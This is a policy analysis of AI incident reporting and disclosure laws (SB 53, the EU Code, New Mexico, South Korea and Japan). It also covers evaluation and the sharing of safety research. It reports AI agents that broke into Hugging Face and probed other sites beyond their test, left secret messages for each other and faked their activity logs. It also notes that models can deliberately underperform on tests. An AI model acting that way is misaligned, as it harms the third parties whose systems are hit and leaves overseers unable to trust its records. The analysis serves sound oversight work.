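At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident didn't meet any of the four parts of the definition.

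Three of the four clauses are easy to apply. The clauses on model weights and loss of control both require a death or bodily injury, and the attack is not known to have caused either. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but that is not enough without a death or injury. The clause on catastrophic risk fits the agents' conduct well, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but an intrusion into part of one company's infrastructure falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of property damage.

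The clause on deceptive models more plausibly applies. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like using a deceptive technique to subvert the developer's monitoring.

SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, so KQED seems to go too far in writing that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI said it wanted models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" so that it could measure their cyber capabilities, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). OpenAI could answer that evading detection is part of hacking, but it presumably didn't intend the models to evade its own monitoring staff.

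The outcome would then depend on whether the deception demonstrated a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Several hundred agents joining an attack and falsifying records of what they did seems like it could meet that standard. A defender of OpenAI could say that the agents were seeking test answers, that the damage was limited, and that the company already knew its models were good at hacking. The official's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the text can also be read the other way. Snow also spoke before METR published its findings in late August, and may not have known about the logs.

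If the attack did qualify, OpenAI's 15-day reporting period began by 20 July at the latest and ended by 4 August. OpenAI had already made the attack public by then, so the state would have gained little from a report. The threshold matters much more for a developer that would rather not disclose an incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

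State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Audits might have exposed the weak test environment sooner, but that is speculation, and Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill.

### Why OpenAI told the EU

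OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable whether or not anyone gets hurt. Here is how the attack fits the Code's tiers:

- **2 days, critical infrastructure:** probably not. Hugging Face matters a great deal to AI developers, but the disruption would have to be serious and irreversible.
- **5 days, serious cybersecurity breach:** yes, on any ordinary reading.
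- **10 days, death:** no.
- **15 days, serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights:** perhaps, for property, but the 5-day deadline would already apply.

The AI Act's reporting duty already applied in July, although the Commission could enforce it only from August. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so the initial report would have been due on 25 July. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, confirms that OpenAI notified EU authorities.

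A developer might argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it has never released. That argument would not have helped OpenAI much, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. It could matter a lot in a case involving only unreleased models.

OpenAI's notice to the EU is therefore consistent with California's position. A California regulator has to find an injury, a catastrophe or a dangerous deception, while the European AI Office needs only a serious breach. Even the EU's wider definition would not have covered the attack on the University of New Mexico, because a failed attack is not a breach. At most, a signatory might have to include it as near-miss data in its final report on a related incident.

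The European rules also require neither an independent investigation after a report arrives nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers, as GovAI points out.

### Harm is easy to prove and events come early

A reporting threshold based on harm is easy to check against medical records and insurance claims. But a report triggered by harm comes too late to prevent it, and a developer can have several near misses without having to report them.

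A threshold based on events can trigger a report before anyone is hurt, but it is hard to decide which events are too minor to report. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and US Census Bureau data. It found no use of credentials and no access to accounts or non-public information, as Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports. OpenAI said that notifying an organisation does not mean there was a security incident. Transluce, which also found agents on other government sites, said they were sometimes "violating explicit usage policies". Few people would want an emergency office to open a case every time an agent violates a website's terms of use.

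Applying four possible triggers to these cases shows how much depends on the choice:

| Trigger | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three organisations | Medicare portal | University of New Mexico | SEC public pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, injury or catastrophe | No | No | No | No | No |
| Unauthorized access to another's system | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Attempted unauthorized access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
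| Any unintended activity on an outside site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The trigger in the break-in clause drafted earlier covers three of the five incidents. Adding attempts would also cover the university incident. An attempt leaves traces on both the target's servers and the developer's, so a prosecutor can look for evidence in either place. Whether something counts as "unintended activity" depends on what the developer intended, and evidence of that comes mainly from the developer.

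Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. That principle is sensible, and it now supports a wider reporting trigger, because agents that break into other people's systems have become a demonstrated risk.

### Proposals to widen the rules

GovAI makes seven recommendations, and the events of 2026 illustrate the need for most of them:

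1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses, such as the attempt on the university.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. This is not a trivial addition, because earlier designs often left those stages out. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, covers only incidents after a model's deployment, so it would have missed the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.
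3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that the developer cannot limit them to 18 days.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the activity it found to OpenAI.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

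The rule on preserving data is probably the easiest to enforce. If a law lists the logs that must exist, an investigator can ask for them and check that they do. It is also simple to check whether a developer has written a repair plan. "Ensuring lessons are shared across industry" is still an aspiration as worded, because it doesn't specify what counts as a lesson or how much of it to share.

In a LinkedIn post of 21 August, OpenAI called on California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Because the conduct only has to be capable of this, the definition covers some near misses. But the requirement that confidential information be at risk might exclude the University of New Mexico case, where the agents were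 after an archival photograph.

More importantly, a duty to monitor does not require developers to report what they find. It would complement a reporting rule, because a developer that has to monitor its agents will find it harder to claim that it discovered nothing. The Medicare episode went unnoticed for at least six weeks. But unless the definition of a critical safety incident is changed to match, developers could learn more about their agents' behavior under OpenAI's amendment without having to tell the state.

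OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. An expert interviewed for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that tougher rules might protect the company's lead, since smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the safeguards. Even if that was part of OpenAI's motive, it has little bearing on whether the monitoring is worthwhile.

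In response to the attempt on the university, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, and state representative Linda Serrato announced a bill called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Safety and Accountability Act. It would require developers to report a loss-of-control incident within 24 hours or face civil penalties, and a new office in the state's justice department would enforce it. Torrez and Serrato plan to introduce the bill in the session that begins in January 2027.

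The university case came to light four months after the event, so a 24-hour deadline is useful only if the bill specifies what starts it. The reasonable-belief wording used in New York and Illinois would work fairly well if the bill also required developers to monitor their agents. The bill also needs to define "loss of control", because it is unclear whether the term covers agents that repeatedly request a photograph from a website.

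One part of the bill would give the state a source of evidence that the developer does not control. Owners of data centers in New Mexico would have to alert the state if they detected "anomalous" use by their AI customers, or face financial penalties. However, "anomalous" is vague, and the owners may see little of what their customers' models are doing.

California may also act. On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that include expanding safety incident reporting and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). In early December these were still only recommendations to a legislature that was about to return, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues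 also urge California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They include how that information is triaged among the early choices that will shape the law for years.

### Three objections to near-miss reporting

The case for reporting near misses is that a weakness that causes a harmless event can later cause a harmful one. In the spring and early summer, OpenAI's agents probed the University of New Mexico, the platform Data USA and an Australian health institute, and in July they broke into Hugging Face. An early report about the university might have led someone to ask how the agents were getting online and what they did when a website refused them. It might also have gone unread among too many other reports, which is one objection to reporting near misses.

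Agents work fast and in large numbers. Transluce examined thousands of requests to a single web security service and found signs of agent activity from as early as 6 March. If each blocked request counted as a near miss, one training run could generate more reports than a state office could handle.

Legislators could avoid much of this problem by requiring a report for each episode instead of each action. The attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents would then require one report. Legislators could also require prompt reports of successful break-ins and periodic summaries of failed ones, similar to SB 53's summaries of internal risk. There would still be many reports, and reading them would require paid staff.

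Vague wording is harder to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares "critical safety incident" to the wording of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Four years after Congress passed that law, the incidents that companies must report under it still had no settled definition. If officials struggle to define a serious cyberattack, they will also struggle to define an event that could have been one.

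"Could have caused harm" is unworkable as a legal trigger for reporting, since almost anything could have. An attempt to enter a named type of system without permission is a much better trigger, but it would not cover the coding agent that obtained a password and never used it. For cases like that, recommending a voluntary report is probably the best available option.

The third objection is that a near-miss report can incriminate whoever files it, and this risk is real. Torrez and other attorneys general wrote to Congress that when humans do what OpenAI's agents did, "they violate criminal law", and Torrez has reserved the right to sue the company under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and, according to Wiblin, is now suing. OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed its role in that attack, and other developers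 have probably noticed the legal action that followed.

American companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so a state can compel them to report an incident even when the report could incriminate them. The practical risk is that staff will avoid writing down anything that might trigger the reporting deadline. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts incident reports confidentially, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This confidentiality helps a little by keeping reports from the press, but it doesn't by itself stop a prosecutor from using them.

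### What aviation does with near misses

American aviation deals with self-incrimination by sending near-miss reports to an agency that cannot punish anyone. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and unsafe conditions to NASA. Its analysts remove identifying details, send alerts about urgent hazards, and add reports to a public database. NASA has received more than two million reports, an average of over 40,000 a year.

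People who file reports get two protections. Federal aviation regulations bar the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes. Under the FAA's policy, someone who broke a rule inadvertently can also avoid a fine or a licence suspension by showing that they filed a report within ten days. The FAA can still record the violation, and it withholds this second protection from anyone it has found in violation during the previous five years.

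In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examine reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and dams. They distinguish systems meant for learning, which help others avoid the same failure, from systems meant for accountability, which penalise whoever was responsible. One system could in theory do both but rarely does, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. People will not volunteer reports to a regulator that might fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that governments with both goals may need separate systems.

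They also favour having several channels, because no single group sees everything. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation worker. One study they cite estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that had already come from other sources. Eight of the nine industries have reporting systems beyond independent databases like those volunteers now run for AI.

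For frontier AI, this evidence favours mandatory reports to a regulator for successful break-ins, and a confidential channel to a separate body for lesser events. Wei and Heim also describe *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), which proposes a common reporting standard across government, industry and non-profits so that information from different channels can be combined.

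The aviation model would need some changes, because NASA's system protects individuals who made honest mistakes, while an AI developer is a company that may have ignored warnings for months. A safe harbour for AI developers should therefore exclude events that cause harm, as the FAA's excludes accidents. It could cover the attempt on the university but should not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

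It may be better to copy the part of aviation's reporting system that lets individuals report. If three engineers know about a near miss, any one of them could write to a body like NASA without waiting for the company's lawyers. They would have less reason to report than pilots do, though, because reporting may help pilots keep their licence, and AI engineers don't need one.

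## How far can a law require developers to disclose evaluation results?

A law can require a developer to publish a report on each new model, under fixed headings and by a fixed date, and can fine it for lying. Ensuring that the tests behind the report were sound is much harder. California and New York barely try. The EU's Code of Practice does more, but developers send most of the information it calls for to the regulator, and the public gets a summary at best.

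### What developers must publish at release

A duty to report incidents applies when an incident occurs, but a law that requires developers to disclose evaluation results must specify when disclosure is due. California and New York chose the release of a model. Under AGORA's copy of SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller developers have to include only seven items, none of which is a safety finding: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

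Large developers must add summaries of four more things:

- the catastrophic-risk assessments they conducted under their own frontier AI framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- any other steps they took to fulfil the framework for that model.

A system card that includes all this satisfies the duty. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has the same list. New York can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million per violation, while California's maximum is always $1 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the maximum in SB 53 was $10 million before amendments.

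The law requires only "summaries", so a developer need not publish its scores, test questions or logs. The duty covers only assessments under the framework, which the developer writes, so if the framework doesn't call for a certain test, the developer has no result to summarise. The developer also has some control over when a new report is due, because its framework must explain how it decides that a modified model has changed enough to need one.

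Neither law sets a standard for the tests. An earlier California State Assembly analysis stated that the bill prescribed no standards for developers' safety plans, and the final act has none either. Governor Newsom had requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), and the legislature cited its principles. In it, Bommasani and colleagues wanted publication requirements "informed by clear standards developed by policymakers". The legislature adopted the publication requirements without the standards. It had a reasonable justification, because Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science, and a test that legislators had fixed in 2025 might be useless by now.

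### Summaries that only the state sees

These laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company never triggers a transparency report, however capable it is. Large developers send the state recurring summaries of the risks from internal use, which cover some of this gap.

The wording is weak, though. A developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that assessed nothing that quarter has nothing to send. Never assessing this risk would probably be a violation, because the developer's framework must describe how it assesses the risk and the developer must comply with its framework. Assessing it rarely might not be a violation, unless the framework set a schedule. Neither act specifies what the summary must contain.

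Both states exempt the summaries from their public records laws. California's annual report to the legislature and governor covers critical safety incidents but not internal use, while New York's may include anything the state office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. New York also lets its office pass the summaries to other government bodies, whereas California's act expressly allows this only for incident reports and whistleblower reports.

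### The European model report

Signatories of the EU Code must give the AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the European market. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the AI Office gets this report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. It must include:

- all evaluation results that matter for understanding the model's systemic risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored each test;
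- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, or a justification for using none;
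- a high-level description of how the developer plans to develop the model further over the next six months.

The conditions under which the justification would fail may be the most useful item on this list. If a developer calls a model safe because it can't run unsupervised for more than an hour, the AI Office can later check whether that still holds. If one of the conditions is met and materially undermines the justification, the developer must update the report.

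A near miss can also be grounds for updating a model report. The failed break-in at the University of New Mexico hardly fits the Code's incident rules, but the AI Office could still learn of a similar attempt from a revised model report if the attempt undermined the developer's case for the model's safety.

Signatories have some leeway over when they deliver updates. A signatory must hand over an update within five business days of formally approving it, but only has to complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time". The schedule is firmer for a developer's most capable models on the market, which need an updated report at least every six months unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed. A signatory may also deliver a report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, but it must still send an interim version with its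 justification for proceeding.

The duty to inform the public is much narrower. Signatories must publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Code doesn't name anyone who decides whether publication is necessary. A signatory that published nothing could say it saw no need, and the AI Office would have to argue about what publication would have achieved. Europeans who want to read about a new model's risks may therefore depend on the Californian law, which requires developers to publish what they disclose, though it covers less information.

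### South Korea's version

South Korea's AI Basic Act also requires developers to submit safety results to the government. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* summarises Article 32 as requiring operators of AI systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks, run a system for managing safety incidents, and submit the results of these measures to the Minister of Science and ICT. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the ministry set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as California's. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights.

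The results of safety measures do not necessarily include evaluation results, so a company could perhaps satisfy the article by reporting that it had set up a risk management plan, without giving any test scores.

Enforcement is also weak for now. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. The agency also mentions fines for companies that disobey a corrective order, so a developer that submitted nothing would probably receive an order before a fine. The duty may not have applied to anyone at first. In January the Korean government believed that no existing model met the definition, according to a news item reposted as Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

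### What an outsider could prove

Anyone can check on a developer's website whether a transparency report is there, when it appeared, and whether it covers the required headings, but its content is harder to check.

| Question about the report | Could an outsider show a breach? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist, and was it on time? | Easily | The website and the release date |
| Does it cover every heading? | Easily | The report itself |
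| Is a stated result false? | Yes, with access to records | Test logs, staff messages, a whistleblower |
| Is the summary fair? | Sometimes | The full set of results, compared with the summary |
| Was elicitation thorough? | Hardly under the state laws; arguably under the Code | A second test by outside experts |
| Did the tests measure the right danger? | Hardly | Expert opinion, which may be divided |

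Both state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The word "misleading" gives the attorney general some basis for challenging unfair summaries. For example, if a developer runs ten tests of whether a model can help with a biological weapon, and nine are reassuring but one is alarming, the statement that "most tests gave no cause for concern" is true but misleading. But the attorney general would first have to learn about the alarming test, and the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The developer would say that its experts thought the alarming test was flawed, and they may have thought so.

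Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for instance with better prompts, more tools, more computing time or extra training. When elicitation is weak, even accurately reported results understate the model's abilities. A developer that gives its model an hour and no tools can honestly report that it failed to break into a test server, but a criminal might give the same model a week and a full set of hacking tools. Some models can also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. SB 53 doesn't mention elicitation.

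The Code requires signatories to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might realistically misuse the model. It also requires evaluations to have internal validity (the test is sound on its own terms), external validity (the results tell us something about the world outside the test) and reproducibility (other people can repeat the test). The Code lists signs of each, such as a large enough sample, repeated runs under different conditions, and keeping the test questions out of the training data. An official can check several of these signs without deciding whether the whole evaluation was good.

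The random samples help too. If the model refused to answer in four samples out of five, its low score probably reflects those refusals rather than its abilities. The developer draws the samples itself, which is a weakness, but the AI Office can ask for enough of them to make cherry-picking difficult.

Enforcing these duties takes staff who can read an evaluation critically. Anyone can notice that a report is missing, but working out whether a report rests on bad tests could take a team weeks. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would be subject to these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the compute threshold.

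### One model's disclosures against the law

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it released to a restricted group in April 2026, and the documents that accompanied it went well beyond the legal minimum. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite several of the things Anthropic disclosed. Here is how they compare with what SB 53 requires in a transparency report:

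| What Anthropic disclosed | Did SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|
| Detailed benchmark results | No, only a summary of the results of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| A significant leap in cyber capabilities | In summary, if an assessment under its framework found it |
| Wide internal use late in the model's development | No |
| A 24-hour window for alignment stress tests before wide internal use | Only if the window was a step under its framework |
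| A mean fourfold productivity gain among its staff | No |

The EU Code requires signatories to describe how they have used the model to develop other models, but this description goes in the report to the AI Office.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos probably counted as a deployment under SB 53, because outside organisations received the model to use it. The law makes an exception when a third party receives a model primarily to develop or evaluate it. If Anthropic had shared Mythos only with outside testers, it would not have had to publish a transparency report.

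For a model that passed its developer's tests, a large developer could arguably cover all four required summaries in four sentences:

> We assessed the model for the catastrophic risks in our framework. It did not reach any of our thresholds. No third-party evaluators took part. We took no other steps under the framework.

SB 53 sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries it requires, although a prosecutor might object that a very thin one doesn't summarise anything. Most of what makes a long system card informative is therefore voluntary, and a developer under commercial pressure could remove it without breaking the act, unless its own framework promised more.

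### What to disclose about internal deployment

Charnock and colleagues try to supply the headings that the internal-use duties lack. They focus on models that do "privileged tasks" inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. A model counts even if it is also available to the public, because access to the training pipeline can let it do damage that it couldn't do in a customer's browser.

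They sort the information into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; share of internal computing that goes to these models | Outsiders can follow the pace of internal progress and the risk it brings | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up in response |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models run without human steering; share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how bad an internal accident could be | It exposes proprietary workflows and may attract criticism |
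| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems; results of attempts to fool them; misalignment scores | Experts can find weaknesses before an attacker or a model does | It may help attackers or misaligned models evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behavior | Outsiders can see whether anyone is managing the risk | Poor practices embarrass the company, and competitors with better ones may use them as an excuse not to improve |

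Charnock and colleagues would address most of the risks of disclosure by giving the public a high-level summary and giving regulators or trusted evaluators the details through secure channels like those that auditors already use. This seems right for protecting trade secrets and the design of monitoring systems, but it works less well for preventing embarrassment. They admit that confidentiality can't stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate, and that pressure to publish may discourage developers from examining themselves closely.

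One proposal is for developers to report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. The report would preferably be standalone rather than a section in a system card, because ongoing internal work may have nothing to do with the next release. The 90-day rule would be easy to enforce, but "significant change" would need a definition, and usually only the developer would know that a change had happened.

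They single out four disclosures as the most valuable for the least burden. As legal duties, these would differ a lot:

1. **The share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how.** This is the easiest to enforce. It is a number, and code-review records would confirm or contradict it, though a law would have to define a review so that a glance at a thousand lines didn't count.
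2. **The safety mitigations in place.** An inspector could check whether a monitoring system exists and is switched on. How well it works is harder to establish.
3. **The worrying behaviors that the developer monitors, and its planned responses.** A written plan is easy to demand. Its main legal value would come after an incident, when an investigator could compare the response with the plan.
4. **How the capabilities of internal models differ, broadly, from those of public ones.** "Broadly" leaves the developer to decide what to mention, and an outsider would need access to the internal model to dispute the answer.

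Charnock and colleagues recognise that a report may be difficult to verify and that a developer could understate its risks. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That seems too optimistic. The record deters lying only if someone eventually learns the truth, which may never happen with an internal model. Outside checks like those METR has begun, with access to the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, would make their argument much stronger.

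### Government testing before release

A government could also avoid relying on the developer's tests by running its own. According to the government-technology news site MeriTalk, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to develop a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer can decline without breaching any duty, so the framework is purely hortatory.

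The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release and before deploying it after substantial modifications. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

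This duty does well on several of the six tests. Release is a clear trigger, the recipient is named, and the NSA would know whether it had received the model. More importantly, the government would no longer have to prove that the developer's tests were poor, because it could test the model itself. The bill would also address Americans for Responsible Innovation's complaint about SB 53, that "mere transparency is insufficient". Under SB 53, a developer can report an alarming result and release the model the next day, as long as its own framework allows it.

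The bill also has gaps. Only a release triggers a review, so the bill does not cover internal use and would not have required a review of an unreleased model before the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. The deadline protects developers from endless delay, but models would pass by default if the agency lacked the staff to review them in time. Results that go to an intelligence agency are unlikely to reach other developers or the public. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. That is a good reason to involve the NSA when the tests concern weapons, but a weaker reason to exclude everyone else.

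### The record of clinical trials

Medicine has much longer experience with compulsory results reporting. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of many American drug and device trials to register each trial on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov and submit the results, generally within a year of collecting the main data. The act let the FDA seek fines of up to $10,000 a day, a limit that has since risen with inflation.

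As written, the duty passes all six tests, but many sponsors did not comply with it. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the trials, and either on time or late for 64%. Compliance had not improved since July 2018, and the government had not yet fined anyone. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021 and only a handful more over the next few years. By the end of 2024 it had announced no fines.

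AI developers will probably miss a smaller share of deadlines than these sponsors, who missed nearly six in ten. DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of complying that universities and other non-government sponsors had, and that sponsors with many trials complied far more often than those with few. The AI laws cover a small number of large companies, which have legal departments and face press scrutiny at every release. Those companies will probably publish their reports on time, whether or not they face fines.

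Outsiders can find missing clinical trial results because sponsors register each trial near its start, with its planned outcomes and expected completion date. Anyone can then list the trials whose results are overdue. DeVito and colleagues did this without a whistleblower or access to company files. AI evaluations have no such register, so if a developer leaves a test with worrying results out of its summary, outsiders cannot tell from the published record that the test took place.

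A legislature could copy this part of the system by requiring large developers to register each catastrophic-risk evaluation with the state before running it, and to file the result within a set period. The register could stay confidential where the name of a test would reveal too much. It couldn't cover the small tests that engineers improvise every day, and a developer might respond to the requirement by planning fewer formal ones. But for evaluations that a developer has already promised in a framework, an official could see that a result was missing without judging whether the test was good.

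## Can developers be required to share safety research?

A register of evaluations would show which tests a developer had run on its own models. Safety research is broader and includes methods that could make anyone's models safer, mitigations that worked, and negative results, which could save other laboratories months of trying ideas that have already failed. None of the American, European and South Korean laws described so far requires developers to share such research with other developers or the public, and neither does Japan's.

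Regulators do receive some safety research. Signatories of the EU Code must send the AI Office a model report explaining their evaluation methods and safeguards and, after a serious incident, a final report explaining its causes.

### Japan's duty to try

Under Article 6 of Japan's AI Promotion Act of June 2025, universities and other research institutes are to "endeavor" to develop AI, disseminate their results and train specialists (official English version, Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related*, 2025). The article covers AI research in general and doesn't single out safety.

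It is unclear whether Article 6 of Japan's AI Promotion Act applies to companies. A corporate laboratory might count as one of the "other institutes" that research AI, but businesses have their own article, which doesn't mention research results. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* also lists disseminating results among the responsibilities of research institutes.

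Under Article 7, businesses "must cooperate" with measures that the national and local governments take. If the government set up an exchange for safety research, companies would have a legal duty to cooperate with it, though the act doesn't specify what cooperation would involve. The AI headquarters in the Cabinet, which the Prime Minister chairs, may also ask anyone for help when it finds this "particularly necessary".

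The act contains no penalties, as White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* confirms, so a company could refuse. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the government may give advice to a business that violates its obligations and, if necessary, publish its name. The power to name companies seems to rest on a broad reading of the act, which mentions guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures" but not naming.

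Article 6 fails all six tests. It has no trigger, recipient, deadline or sanction. It describes what should be shared only as "results", and an institute that published nothing could still say that it had endeavored. The act does give officials a legal basis for asking, which they would otherwise lack. It also requires the government to review the law in light of international trends, so Japan could make these duties stricter later.

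### What developers share voluntarily

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and each published its results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests. An automated agent built on a Claude model held long simulated conversations with each model, and a second copy of Claude scored the conversations.

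Anthropic published a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most tests, which suggests that the exercise was more than advertising. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, usually even when the users gave no pretext. Every model except o3 had problems with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

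But the exercise was limited. Both companies tested only public models through the ordinary developer interface, and Anthropic couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. A paying customer could have done much of the same work. Anthropic's only advantages over a customer were that OpenAI relaxed some of its external safety filters and that Anthropic could compare results before publication. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI (2025) had launched GPT-5, which neither report covered.

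No second round appears to have followed. The closest thing to a successor is a set of talks on safety coordination between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had been going on for several weeks by mid-September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* adds that the companies are reportedly working on an industry standards body. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also have a voluntary agreement to share some kinds of information, but none of these efforts obliges anyone to publish research.

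It is hard to know how much safety research developers withhold. Bowman and colleagues write that companies like theirs do a significant fraction of the work on alignment evaluations internally and either don't publish it or publish it after long delays, which they say creates blind spots. The admission is credible because it doesn't flatter their employer, but they don't estimate how much goes unpublished, and outsiders couldn't check an estimate. Some of the unpublished work presumably has little value to readers.

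### Five problems with a general duty

A law saying that "a large frontier developer shall share important safety research with other developers" would be almost impossible to enforce, even if the legislature added a deadline and a fine.

Research often has no clear point at which it becomes a result. A team might adjust a new monitoring method for a year without ever declaring it finished. The best solution is to tie the duty to share to an event with a clear date. Clinical trial law uses the date on which the main data are complete, and an AI law could use the day a developer puts a new safeguard into a released model. That would work for mitigations a company adopts but not for negative results, because failed safeguards don't get released.

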